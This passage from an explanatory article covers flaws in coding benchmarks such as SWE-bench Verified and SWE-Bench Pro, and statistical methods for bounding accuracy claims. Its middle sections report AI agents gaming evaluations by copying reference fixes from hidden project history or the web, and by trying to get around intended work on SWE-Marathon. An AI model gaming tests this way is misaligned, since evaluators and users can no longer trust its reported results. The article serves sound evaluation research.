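The remaining 5.1% had other faults. In total, 59.4% of the 138 audited tasks were faulty, which is 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the 500 in the benchmark. This is a minimum, because OpenAI did not audit the other 362. Applying the same rate to all 500 would give 297 faulty tasks, which is surely too many. A test that rejects correct fixes makes models fail, so most such tests should be among the tasks that o3 often failed, which are the ones OpenAI audited. Contamination can hide some faulty tests, though. If o3 had memorized the name `get_annotation`,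 it would have passed that task every time, and the task would not have been in the audit.

If no model could pass the 82 faulty tasks, the highest possible score would be 83.6%. The record at the time was 80.9%, so a model would have had to solve 97% of the remaining tasks to reach it. The leading models more likely passed some of the faulty tasks, as GPT-5.2 did.

Eight months earlier, Brand and Denain had estimated that only 5% to 10% of the tasks were faulty. They also started with tasks that models had failed, in this case the 85 that none of the five best systems on the public leaderboard had solved. They checked 40 of these and judged 14, or 35%, to be invalid. If that rate holds for all 85, about 6% of the benchmark is invalid. If it also holds for tasks that only one or two of the five systems had solved, the total rises to 10%.

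Ten percent of the benchmark is 50 tasks. If 35% of the tasks in the pool were faulty, the pool held about 143 tasks, almost the same as OpenAI's 138. The gap between 10% and 16.4% therefore comes almost entirely from how often reviewers found a fault in the tasks they read. The 35% is based on only 40 tasks and has a margin of about 15 points, so chance can explain part of the difference but probably not all of it. Brand and Denain say they were deliberately strict, so a lenient standard is not the obvious explanation. OpenAI had at least six engineers read each task, which gave them more chances to notice a fault.

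Both audits selected tasks that models had failed, so they could find label errors that make scores too low but were unlikely to find ones that make scores too high. This is because the benchmark records a success when a test accepts a wrong fix.

### Tests that accept wrong fixes

To find the second kind, Yu and colleagues collected 11,041 fixes that had passed the original tests. The fixes came from the 30 leading agents; an agent is a language model together with the software that lets it read files, edit them and run commands. Yu and colleagues then had GPT-5 write stricter tests in two stages.

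In the first stage, GPT-5 wrote extra tests for each task from the issue, the reference fix and the original tests. A program identified which lines of code depend on the fix, and GPT-5 added tests for any of those lines that had not yet run. In the second stage, GPT-5 altered the reference fix in ways that looked plausible but were meant to be wrong. If an altered fix still passed, GPT-5 wrote a test to catch it. If an altered fix was equivalent to the original but failed a test, GPT-5 loosened that test.

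The stricter tests rejected 2,184 of the 11,041 fixes (19.8%). In half of the 500 tasks, they rejected at least one previously accepted fix. The leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which put it in fifth place. In a sample of 100 rejected fixes, nearly half had errors in their basic logic. Many of the others handled the main case in the issue but missed related ones.

Some of these rejections are debatable. In one Django task, a program has to pass a database password to another program, which accepts only text. The reference fix converts the password to text first. The original test used a password that was already text, so 25 fixes without the conversion passed. They would fail if someone set the password as a number. That is a real weakness, but the issue didn't mention it, so a test for it might count as too wide by OpenAI's standard.

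GPT-5 could see the reference fix, so this risk exists in every task. Yu and colleagues inspected the new tests for all 500 tasks, found 53 tasks in which the tests demanded details of the reference fix, and corrected those tests. Leaving out the 53 tasks lowers the share of rejected fixes to 15.2%. The new tests also don't repair the original ones that were too narrow or too wide, so 62.2% may underestimate the leading agent's true success rate.

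All of the top 30 agents changed rank, by up to 11 places. Their original scores were all between 70.4% and 78.8%, so small changes in score could move an agent several places. Yu and colleagues also retested 29 models that had used the same simple software, with scores from 8% to 74.4%. None of these moved by more than three places, and the top model stayed first. As on ImageNet, the order was much more stable among models whose scores were further apart.

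### Fixes that a maintainer would merge

Even a fix that does what the issue asks may be too badly written for a project to accept. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, asked four maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest to review 296 fixes by five models as if they were real pull requests. The fixes covered 95 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each fix.

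The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human fixes, all of which had been merged at the time, and accepted only 68% of them. METR divided the models' merge rates by this figure, so a model whose fixes the maintainers would merge for 34% of the tasks gets an adjusted rate of 50%. On average, the adjusted rates were 24 percentage points below the models' test scores, and the unadjusted rates were 35 points below. Even after the adjustment, maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI fixes that passed the tests. Some of these fixes did not solve the problem or broke other code, which agrees with the results of Yu and colleagues. Others worked but were badly written or ignored the project's conventions, which no test of behaviour can detect.

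Each model had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human developers usually revise their work after a review, so the gap is not a limit on what the models could do. The models are also old by now; the latest is Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. The 68% has a margin of error of about 13 points because it is based on 47 fixes, and METR's error bars don't include this uncertainty.

METR also had maintainers review 31 fixes that had failed the tests, covering 27 tasks, and they would have accepted a fix for only one task. This may be compatible with OpenAI's finding that many tests are unfair. METR's sample included failures by weaker models on ordinary tasks, while OpenAI chose tasks that o3 often failed. A fix can also be wrong even when the test is unfair. And one task in 27 is compatible with a true rate of almost one in five.

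### SWE-Bench Pro

In the February article, OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, which Scale AI had designed to avoid several of these problems. *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) describes 1,865 tasks from 41 projects. Anyone can download 731 of the tasks, which come from 11 projects. Another 858, from 12 other projects, are private, and the remaining 276 come from code that Scale AI bought from start-ups.

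To limit overlap with training data, Deng and colleagues took SWE-Bench Pro's public tasks from projects with licences such as the GPL, which require anyone who distributes a modified version to share its code. They expected this to discourage companies from training on the code. They also capped each project at about 100 tasks. The 11 projects contribute between 50 and 100 tasks each, so the effective number of projects is about 10 or 11, compared with 3.9 for SWE-bench Verified. The reference fixes are also larger, averaging 107 changed lines in four files. To make the tests fairer, people added a list of requirements to each description and, where necessary, the names of functions that the tests use.

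Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro*, a summary of the first results, reports a best score of 23.3% on the public tasks, by GPT-5. Eight months later the record was 80.3%. Better models don't explain the whole rise, since the paper's own table lists GPT-5 at 41.8%, presumably with different settings.

OpenAI then audited this benchmark too and published the results in July 2026 as *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automatic filter checked the descriptions, the tests and the models' attempts, and flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents investigated each flagged task in its original code, and a researcher then made the final decision, judging 200 tasks (27.4% of the 731) broken. Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task and judged 249 (34.1%) broken. OpenAI put the share at about 30% and retracted its recommendation. The true share may be higher, since nobody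 reviewed the 445 tasks the filter passed.

The added requirements did not solve the problem of unfair tests and sometimes made it worse. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes a task that specifies one space where the hidden test requires two, so a model that follows the instructions fails. In a task from the flipt project, the original code treated "is not one of" as "is one of". The developers later corrected this, but the benchmark kept the earlier tests, which a correct program fails.

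That example comes from an independent audit of 100 randomly chosen tasks, which appeared the day after OpenAI recommended the benchmark. The audit most often found the opposite fault, tests that barely check the requested feature. A random sample can reveal such tests because it includes tasks that models usually pass. Yu and colleagues applied their method to 150 tasks that at least one agent had passed, and the stricter tests rejected an accepted fix in 97 of them. OpenAI's agents found weak tests in only 4.1% of the benchmark, and its engineers found them in 9.4%. The standards differ, because Yu and colleagues counted a task if even one fix was rejected. OpenAI's filter also relied partly on records of failed attempts, which provide little evidence of tests that are too easy to pass.

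### How a model can score 80.3% when 30% of the tasks are broken

A score of 80.3% on 731 tasks means the model passed 587, which is more than the number of sound tasks by either of OpenAI's counts. The table shows the fewest broken tasks it could have passed, assuming it solved every sound one.

| | Agents' count | Engineers' count |
|---|---|---|
| Broken tasks | 200 | 249 |
| Sound tasks | 531 | 482 |
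| Score for solving every sound task (%) | 72.6 | 65.9 |
| Broken tasks passed, at least | 56 | 105 |
| Broken tasks with weak tests | 30 | 69 |
| Other broken tasks passed, at least | 26 | 36 |

Weak tests explain part of the excess because they make a task easier to pass. But even a model that passed every task with weak tests must also have passed at least 26 or 36 tasks with other faults, such as tests that are too strict. If it solved 95% of the sound tasks instead of all of them, it must have passed 83 of the 200 broken tasks, or 129 of the 249.

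A model can sometimes pass an unfair test by guessing the function name the test expects, especially if the name follows the project's conventions, or by recalling the fix from its training data. OpenAI's search for contamination found some cases in SWE-Bench Pro, but they were fewer and milder than in SWE-bench Verified, and no model reproduced a whole fix word for word.

A third way is to look up the fix during the test. Programmers keep a project's history in a hidden folder next to its code, and according to VentureBeat, the benchmark's test environments included the full history, including the reference fix. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) found agents using this history or searching for the fixed code online. CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes hiding the history and blocking GitHub, and warns that stronger models may find other ways to get the fix. Kirgis, Kapoor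 and colleagues (2026) argue in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* that evaluators should read the record of what an agent did, because a copied fix gets the same pass mark as an original one.

Nobody has published a breakdown of the 80.3% by these causes. Scores have since risen, and Morph, a software vendor, lists a developer-reported 89.9% for Claude Opus 5.5. If that score covers the same 731 tasks, the model passed at least 126 of the 200 tasks that OpenAI's agents had judged broken.

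Morph also reports that Scale AI released a validated version in September 2026 with 642 public tasks, 89 fewer than before. OpenAI had counted at least 200 broken tasks, so unless Scale AI repaired many of those it kept, the two companies disagree about which tasks are sound.

### Claims that the scores support

A score of 80% on SWE-bench Verified supports the claim that an agent can pass the developers' tests on about four in five small, clearly described tasks from twelve popular Python projects, most of which its model has probably seen in training. It doesn't show that four in five fixes are correct, or that a maintainer would merge them. A 20-point lead over another model that used the same software is good evidence of greater skill at such tasks, but a two-point lead is not.

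The agents being compared have to use the same software because it affects the score so much. GPT-5.4 nano, a small OpenAI model, solved 37.4% of SWE-Bench Pro when CAIS gave it only a command line and 52.1% with Codex, OpenAI's coding tool.

On SWE-Bench Pro, a score supports a similar claim about larger changes with detailed requirements in 11 public projects, provided the agent could not look up the fixes. A model can score above roughly 66% to 73% only by passing broken tasks. Above that range, a higher score may reflect a greater number of sound fixes, better guesses about hidden requirements or a better memory of the projects, and the score alone doesn't show which.

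### What current coding evaluations do differently

Some evaluators have kept SWE-bench Verified but changed how they run it. Epoch AI's current results page, *SWE-bench Verified*, labels the benchmark "Flawed". Epoch AI uses the 484 tasks that run reliably on its computers, cuts off network access and deletes all project history dated after the issue.

The Decoder reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis replaced SWE-Bench Pro with DeepSWE in its coding index in June 2026, because some models had copied fixes from the project history. The switch raised the index score of Codex with GPT-5.5 from 65 to 76, ahead of Claude Code with Opus 4.8 at 73. The two benchmarks also have different tasks, so copying may not explain the whole change.

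DeepSWE has 113 tasks from 91 projects. According to Epoch AI, DeepSWE's makers wrote the tasks from scratch and never submitted the solutions to the projects. With so few tasks per project, the effective number of projects can be as high as 81. But with only 113 tasks, a score of 70% has a margin of error of about 8 points. *SWE-Marathon* (2026), which tests much longer projects, has only 20 tasks, so a score of 30% has a margin of about 20 points. Its makers had reviewers attack the tests to find shortcuts, but agents still tried to get around the intended work in 13.8% of recorded attempts.

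The November 2026 version of the index uses a benchmark meant to measure what METR's maintainers judged. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes the benchmark's first version, made by Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin. Maintainers of 36 open-source projects wrote the tasks and set out what a change would need before they would merge it. Each task's author then tested the grading by writing a wrong solution that might pass and a right but unusual one that might fail. For some tasks, a language model adapts the tests to the names the agent chose, so a function no longer has to be called `get_annotation`.

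Lu and colleagues report 81% fewer grading errors than on SWE-Bench Pro, but Cognition made the comparison itself and has an interest in the result. Grading by a language model can also introduce new errors.

Under Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Index Methodology*, agents have internet access in the FrontierCode tasks, but an attempt scores zero if a check finds that the agent looked up the original solution. The index also includes Terminal-Bench 4.1, whose makers corrected tests that had rejected valid solutions. Artificial Analysis then rescored saved attempts with the new tests.

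Cognition keeps the FrontierCode tasks private to prevent contamination, so without its cooperation, outsiders can't audit them as they did the public tasks of SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro.

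## How evaluators can limit their claims to what the data support

OpenAI audited SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro only after leading developers had been using them to report progress. Evaluators can avoid some of the problems of such late checks by deciding, before running any model, what the score will be evidence for.

### Naming the population and choosing the quantity

In *Best Practice* (2026), NAAIMES, a network of nine countries and the European Union, recommends that independent evaluators define in advance exactly what a test measures and state what it leaves out, because the definition limits what they can claim afterwards. For example, "fixing small, clearly described bugs in popular Python projects" would fit the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, while "coding ability" is too vague to limit the claims. The guidance builds on AI 800-2, a NIST draft on choosing benchmarks, running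 them and reporting the results. NIST released the draft in January 2026 and, in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, asked for comments by the end of March.

A benchmark's name may not reveal what it leaves out. *BenchBrowser* (Diddee, Yauney and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that searches more than 20 collections of benchmarks for questions that match a user's intended use. When the researchers changed "programming in Python" to "programming in Go", the number of available questions fell sharply. A high score for "programming" may therefore be mostly evidence about Python. The tool doesn't replace reading the questions, since only about 56% of those it found for concrete everyday tasks were relevant.

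The evaluator then chooses between benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy. In the NIST report *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (AI 800-3), Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) estimated both for 22 leading language models on GPQA Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard and Global-MMLU Lite. On GPQA Diamond, some pairs of models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

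In an invented example, models A and B answer the same 200 questions ten times each, and A averages 72% and B 69%. If the variance between repeated attempts at a question averages 0.07 for each model, the standard error of the gap on these 200 questions is √(2 × 0.07/2,000), or 0.8 points. The 3-point gap is more than three times as large, so A is better on these questions. But the gap also varies from question to question. If the standard deviation of that variation is 37 points, the standard error of the gap as an estimate for other questions of the same kind is 37/√200, or 2.6 points. A 3-point gap could then easily be due to the choice of questions.

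Keller and colleagues recommend mixed models, a statistical method that analyses all the models and questions together. In its simplest form,

log(p/(1 − p)) = the model's ability + the question's easiness

where p is the chance of a right answer, and the values for easiness follow a bell curve. Because every model's answers help to estimate how easy each question is, the method gave narrower intervals for generalized accuracy than simple averages did. It also separates two sources of chance error. As NIST reports, the models averaged about 83% on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one with questions about small tables and one on judging whether arguments are valid. On the table task, models were more consistent when they repeated a question, but their results varied more between questions. An evaluator who wants a more precise score there should add questions, while repeating questions helps more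 on the other task.

The narrower intervals depend on the assumed form of the model, which the evaluator can partly check against the data. They don't correct for selection bias.

### When to use clustered standard errors

Miller's clustered standard errors account for questions with a common origin, but they are not always appropriate when questions fall into groups. Abadie, Athey and colleagues (2017), in *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?*, argue that the decision depends on how the researchers drew the sample and what population they want to describe. The sampling process justifies clustering when the population contains clusters that are missing from the sample.

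"When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?" simulates a population of ten million units in 100 clusters to show how unnecessary clustering can overstate uncertainty. About 1% of the units were drawn at random, so every cluster was in the sample, and the average effect of a yes-or-no factor was estimated. The ordinary standard error, 0.004, was correct. The clustered one was 0.100 because the factor raised the outcome in half the clusters and lowered it in the other half. A researcher who chose the clustered standard error because it differed from the ordinary one would have reported an interval 25 times too wide.

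A reading test needs clustering by passage because the particular passages are of no interest in themselves. MMLU does not need clustering by subject if the claim concerns only its 57 subjects and the questions are a random sample within each. Similarly, evaluators using SWE-bench Verified can ignore the clusters if they only want to describe bugs in its twelve projects and the tasks are a fair sample of those bugs. To describe Python projects in general, they need to cluster by project, and the effective number of projects is only 3.9.

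### Putting bounds on what the test leaves out

Reweighting by group can correct a test set in which some kinds of case are rare, but not one in which they are absent. An evaluator can still work out the best and worst possible results, a method known for the work of the economist Charles Manski. Suppose 30% of the cases in the target population are of kinds that the test leaves out, and the model gets 80% of the others right. Then

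accuracy on the whole population = 0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × x

where x is the model's unknown accuracy on the missing kinds. Since x must lie between 0% and 100%, the accuracy on the whole population lies between 56% and 86%. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) gives the general rule that the width of the range equals the missing share, here 30 points. More test items of the kinds already covered can't narrow it. They only reduce the chance error, which with 500 random items stretches the range to between 54% and 88%.

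An evaluator who reports 80% for the whole population assumes that the model does equally well on the missing kinds. This may be true, but the test provides no evidence for it. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) recommends adding assumptions one at a time and reporting how much each narrows the range. If the missing cases are no easier than the others, the upper bound falls from 86% to 80%. If the model also gets at least half of them right, the lower bound rises from 56% to 71%. A reader who doubts the second assumption can use the range of 56% to 80%.

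The ranges are often frustratingly wide. According to *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), the statistician William Cochran tried such bounds for surveys in 1953 and abandoned them as too conservative. They are especially wide for comparisons. If model A leads model B by 10 points on the covered 70% of the population, its lead on the whole population lies between 7 − 30 = −23 points and 7 + 30 = 37 points, so either model could be better overall. But A's lead on the covered cases may be well established, and *Instrumental Variables* (2014) warns that researchers who report only the bounds leave out such information. It therefore makes sense to report the result on the covered cases along with the bounds.

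Evaluators have to get the missing share from outside the test, for example from a record of what users ask. If that record is wrong, so are the bounds. The calculation also assumes that the test items are a fair sample of the kinds they cover.

### Holding out whole sources

When a claim covers hospitals or code projects that contributed no training data, the test set should come from such sources. The COVID-19 models and the detectors of vulnerable code did much worse on data from new sources than on held-out data from the sources used in training. One new source is enough to reveal a large drop in accuracy, but evaluators need several to estimate how much accuracy varies between sources.

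Suppose an evaluator tests a finished model at five new hospitals, with so many X-rays at each that chance error within a hospital is negligible. The model gets 91%, 84%, 88%, 76% and 86% right. The average is 85% and the standard deviation between hospitals is 5.7 points. With only five hospitals, the 95% margin is 2.78 standard errors instead of 1.96, so the average for hospitals of this kind is 85% ± 7 points. A hospital deciding whether to buy the model needs the range for a single new hospital, which is much wider because that hospital may itself be unusual. The margin is then 2.78 × 5.7 × √(1 + 1/5) = 17 points, so the model could get as few as 68% right there.

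Both margins assume that the five hospitals are like a random draw from all the hospitals the claim covers. Hospitals that volunteer for a study may have better equipment or more carefully kept records. They may also share an equipment manufacturer or a region, in which case they differ less from one another than the hospitals the claim covers do.

Evaluators of language models often can't hold out a source, because they don't know what the developer trained on. They can write new questions or use material that appeared after the training data ends. Neither step guarantees that the questions differ much from the training data, as the newly published protein structures showed, so results at each level of similarity are still useful where that similarity can be measured.

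### Auditing a random sample of labels

To estimate how many labels are wrong, the evaluator draws items at random and has experts answer them without seeing the recorded labels. If 12 of 200 labels turn out to be wrong, the estimated error rate is 6%, but the usual formula for the margin of error is unreliable when errors are rare. A better method is the Wilson interval, which includes every error rate whose expected result is within 1.96 standard errors of 12 in 200, with the standard error calculated from that rate. Here it runs from about 3.5% to 10%. Even if the experts found no errors in 200 items, the true error rate could be 1.5%.

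The simplest way to account for label errors in a score is to assume the worst case. If 10% of the labels are wrong, a recorded score of 80% is compatible with a true accuracy from 70% to 90%. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove that the error rate alone cannot narrow this range, except where it would extend below 0% or above 100%. A benchmark is certain to rank two models correctly only if their true accuracies differ by more than twice the error rate, or 12 points if 6% of the labels are wrong. The limit given for exam questions, 6.4 points, is smaller because it counted only the gap on correctly keyed questions.

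Regrading the model's answers to the 200 audited items gives a much narrower range. Suppose that on the 12 items with wrong labels, the model was right but lost the point seven times, gained an undeserved point twice, and was wrong under both labels three times. It should have had five more points out of 200, so the corrected score is 80% + 2.5% = 82.5%. The correction has a standard error of

√((9/200 − 0.025²)/200) = 1.5 points

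because nine of the 200 marks changed. Its margin is therefore about 3 points, compared with the 10 points of the worst case. The evaluator has to regrade every model separately, since another model may have matched more of the wrong labels.

An audit has to check a random sample of items for its error rate to apply to the whole test. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified checked items that a model often failed, so its error rate doesn't apply to the rest of the test. Experts also have to agree on what counts as an error. They disagreed about some questions in Humanity's Last Exam, and a margin of error for sampling doesn't account for that disagreement.

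### Combining a few checked answers with many automatic ones

Experts are too slow to grade thousands of long answers, so evaluators often use a judge, a second language model that marks each answer right or wrong. NAAIMES advises checking automatic scores against human judgements on a representative sample. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed a general method that uses such a sample to correct the automatic results. For an accuracy score it works much like the regrading above:

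estimate = judge's average mark on the unchecked answers + average of (expert's mark − judge's mark) on the checked answers

The first term has little chance error but includes the judge's bias, and the second removes that bias. The method needs no assumption about how good the judge is, but the checked answers must be a random sample from the same population as the unchecked ones, and the experts must be right.

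Suppose a judge accepts 85% of 10,000 answers from a new model. Experts check 200 other answers and find 180 right (90%) and 20 wrong. The judge rejected 16 of the right answers and accepted 8 of the wrong ones, so it accepted 172 of the 200, or 86%. The correction is therefore 90% − 86% = 4 points.

| Method | Estimate (%) | Standard error (points) | Equivalent number of expert-checked answers |
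|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 85.0 | 0.4 | None, because its bias is unknown |
| Experts alone | 90.0 | 2.1 | 200 |
| Judge plus full correction | 89.0 | 2.5 | about 150 |
| Judge plus correction, with the best weight | 89.6 | 1.9 | about 250 |

The full correction is less precise than the experts' marks alone because this judge makes so many mistakes. *PPI++* (2023) solves this problem by taking a weighted average of the corrected estimate and the experts' average, with the weight chosen to give the smallest error. Here the corrected estimate gets a weight of 37%. With the 10,000 automatic marks, the evaluator needs about 50 fewer expert checks.

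Dorner and colleagues prove that an unbiased method of this kind can effectively multiply the number of checked answers by at most 1/(1 − ρ²), however many automatic marks it uses. Here ρ is the correlation between the judge's marks and the true ones. If the judge's marks are right at least half the time, but no more often than the model's answers, ρ² is at most 0.5 and the factor is at most 2.

As models improve, there are fewer wrong answers to find, and a judge of a given quality becomes less useful. If a model is right 90% of the time and a judge marks 10% of the answers incorrectly, the most useful judge with that error rate rejects every wrong answer and an equal number of right ones. Half of its rejections are then false alarms, ρ² is 0.44, and the factor is 1.8.

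In tests on MMLU and MT-Bench, which compares chatbots, the best possible factor was often well below 2 and reached 2 or more only when leading models judged a much weaker one. The limit of 2 doesn't apply when checking an answer is much easier than producing it, as with some mathematical proofs. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the model, the limit rises to 4. A more sophisticated way of choosing which answers to check can also help, but in the researchers' experiments it rarely added more than a factor of 2.

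The correction is necessary even when the judge model usually agrees with experts. Llama 3 70B answers 79% of MMLU questions correctly, but when Dorner and colleagues used its answers as the key, the order of the ten best models changed considerably. On yes-or-no questions, the order can even reverse. If the better models are right wherever the judge is right, any other question they answer correctly is one the judge got wrong, so their correct answer is marked wrong.

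Another approach uses the judge's error rates directly, as in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026). The simplest version starts from the fact that the judge accepts some share of right answers and some share of wrong ones:

true accuracy = (share accepted − acceptance rate for wrong answers) / (acceptance rate for right answers − acceptance rate for wrong answers)

In the example, this gives (0.85 − 0.40)/(0.911 − 0.40) = 88%. But the 40% is estimated from only 20 wrong answers. If the judge really accepts half of all wrong answers, the result is 85%. Rates measured on one model also may not hold for the next, since a judge may be more lenient towards one model's answers than another's. According to *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026), this makes comparisons between models fragile.

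### Keeping test data private

Even with these precautions, results can be misleading if a model has already seen the test answers, a problem known as contamination. NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) Overview & Road Map* (July 2026) describes a programme in which NIST keeps the test data and developers submit their models for testing. Organisations with unpublished data can contribute a dataset and a task, and NIST reports how leading models perform on it, with measures of uncertainty. The programme started with three tests and results from one model, and NIST hopes to expand it to hundreds of tasks.

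NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) FAQs* lists the first subjects as quantum dots (tiny semiconductor devices), genomics and events in videos, and warns users not to expect similar results on new data and tasks. Keeping the data private prevents one kind of overlap but does not correct selection bias. Organisations volunteer the data, so even hundreds of tasks would be a convenience sample of the tasks people want AI for.

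Developers who submit many versions of a model to a private test can still tune it to the hidden items. Such tuning had little effect on ImageNet, but private tests are often much smaller. Outsiders also can't check private labels, so errors in a private answer key could mislead people for longer than errors in a public one. An evaluator can reduce this risk by letting outside experts audit a random sample in confidence and publishing the error rate they find.

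### Whether a non-random test set can support an accuracy claim

Goldman and Tsotsos would object that most of these steps come too late, because almost no image test set is a random sample and making the set larger doesn't fix that. They consider two remedies from survey statistics. An evaluator can fit a statistical model that predicts accuracy from known features of an image, such as lighting, and use it to estimate accuracy on images outside the sample. This works only if the features predict accuracy in the same way inside and outside the sample. Alternatively, the evaluator can estimate each image's chance of entering the test set and give more weight to images with a low chance. This works only if the known features fully explain which images got in and every image had some chance of entering. A picture that nobody put online, for example, has no chance of entering a test set collected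 from the web. Both remedies also usually need a census or a good random sample for comparison, which hardly ever exists for images.

Their objection is strongest for the safety-critical uses they have in mind. They cite an international standard that allows the most critical parts at most one failure in 10,000 uses. To show this with 95% confidence, an evaluator would need about 30,000 randomly chosen cases without a failure. If cases the model handles correctly are twice as likely to enter the test set as cases it fails on, the observed failure rate is about half the true one. A model that fails twice as often as allowed would then appear to meet the standard.

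A weaker claim can survive selection of the same strength. Suppose items the model gets right are twice as likely to be included in the test as items it gets wrong. The odds of a right answer on the test are then double the true odds. A score of 80% means odds of 4 to 1, so the true odds are 2 to 1 and the true accuracy is 67%. If items the model gets wrong are instead twice as likely to be included, the true odds are 8 to 1 and the true accuracy is 89%. An evaluator who assumes that selection is no stronger than this can report a range of 67% to 89%.

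Evaluators can't confirm that assumption from the test set, but earlier re-collections help show what limit is realistic. On the new ImageNet pictures, the odds of a right answer fell by a factor of 1.7 to 1.9 for the three models in the earlier table, and on CIFAR-10 by a factor of 2.4 to 2.9. These factors are only a rough guide because neither set of pictures was a random sample. Still, they suggest that a limit of two to one is too optimistic for some image tests. With a limit of three to one, the range for a score of 80% is 57% to 92%.

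Random sampling is also more feasible than the example of all possible photographs suggests. A company that wants to know how well its assistant answers customers can randomly sample the questions they ask, and the result applies as long as the questions stay similar.

Finally, evaluators can claim only that one model is better than another. When test data for image models were collected again, the models' rankings changed much less than their scores, but rankings also depend on the population. Diddee and colleagues found that the models that ranked highest on multiple-choice questions about Hinduism could come almost last when questions on the same subject asked for the most likely continuation of a text. A ranking therefore also needs a stated population, and a change in question format can be enough to put a test outside that population.

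### How common these practices are

In *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language model benchmarks published at six leading conferences up to 2024. Only 16.0% came with uncertainty estimates or statistical tests. Random sampling played some part in choosing the items for 17.1% and was the only method for 7.0%. Convenience sampling was the only method for 12.3% and part of the method for another 27.0%. About 43% reused items from existing benchmarks, which makes contamination and inherited label errors more likely.

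The builders did better at explaining what they meant to measure. They defined it in 78.2% of the papers, although the reviewers considered nearly half of these definitions contested. In 53.4% of the papers, they offered some evidence that the benchmark measured what they intended.

These figures describe the papers that introduced the benchmarks, and later users can still calculate a margin of error. The review leaves out benchmarks that companies published on their own, and it predates the 2026 guidance. Some categories also required judgement. When two reviewers read the same paper, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

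### Rewriting a headline score

Suppose a company announces that its assistant "answers tax questions with 86% accuracy". The test has 1,000 questions about personal tax, ten from each of 100 case files at one regional tax office. The office chose the files at random and has never published them. The office wants to use the assistant on its help line, where, according to its records, 20% of calls are about business tax, which the test doesn't cover.

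The evaluator first narrows the claim from "tax questions" to "questions that callers to this office ask". The ordinary standard error of the score is 1.1 points. Because the claim covers future cases as well as these 100 files, the evaluator clusters the standard error by file. If results within a file correlate at 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8 and the standard error rises to 1.8 points.

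Next, experts check 200 of the recorded answers and get the same results as in the earlier audit. This raises the score by 2.5 points and adds a standard error of 1.5 points. If the two errors are independent, the combined standard error is √(1.8² + 1.5²) = 2.4 points. The evaluator then adds the business questions, on which the assistant's accuracy could be anywhere from 0% to 100%.

| Step | Population | Accuracy (%) |
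|---|---|---|
| Headline | "Tax questions" | 86 |
| Add the ordinary margin | Personal tax questions like those in the test | 84 to 88 |
| Cluster by case file | The same, including other files from this office | 82 to 90 |
| Correct the wrong answers in the key | The same | 84 to 93 |
| Allow for business tax | All calls to this office | 67 to 95 |

The last row assumes that callers' questions about personal tax are like those in the case files. If callers explain their problems less clearly, the range could be wrong. The test also can't show how accuracy varies between offices, because all the files come from one. The company could therefore write:

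"The assistant correctly answers about 88.5% of personal tax questions like those in this office's case files, with a 95% interval of 84% to 93%. We have not tested business tax, which makes up a fifth of calls. If callers' personal tax questions resemble those in the files, accuracy over all calls is between 67% and 95%. We have no results from other offices."

Most of the width of the last range comes from the missing fifth of calls, so the easiest way to narrow it is to test some business questions. If the assistant answered 70 of 100 randomly chosen business questions correctly, the estimate for all calls would be 0.8 × 88.5% + 0.2 × 70% ≈ 85%, with an interval of 81% to 89%. Testing another 1,000 personal tax questions instead would leave the range at least 20 points wide.
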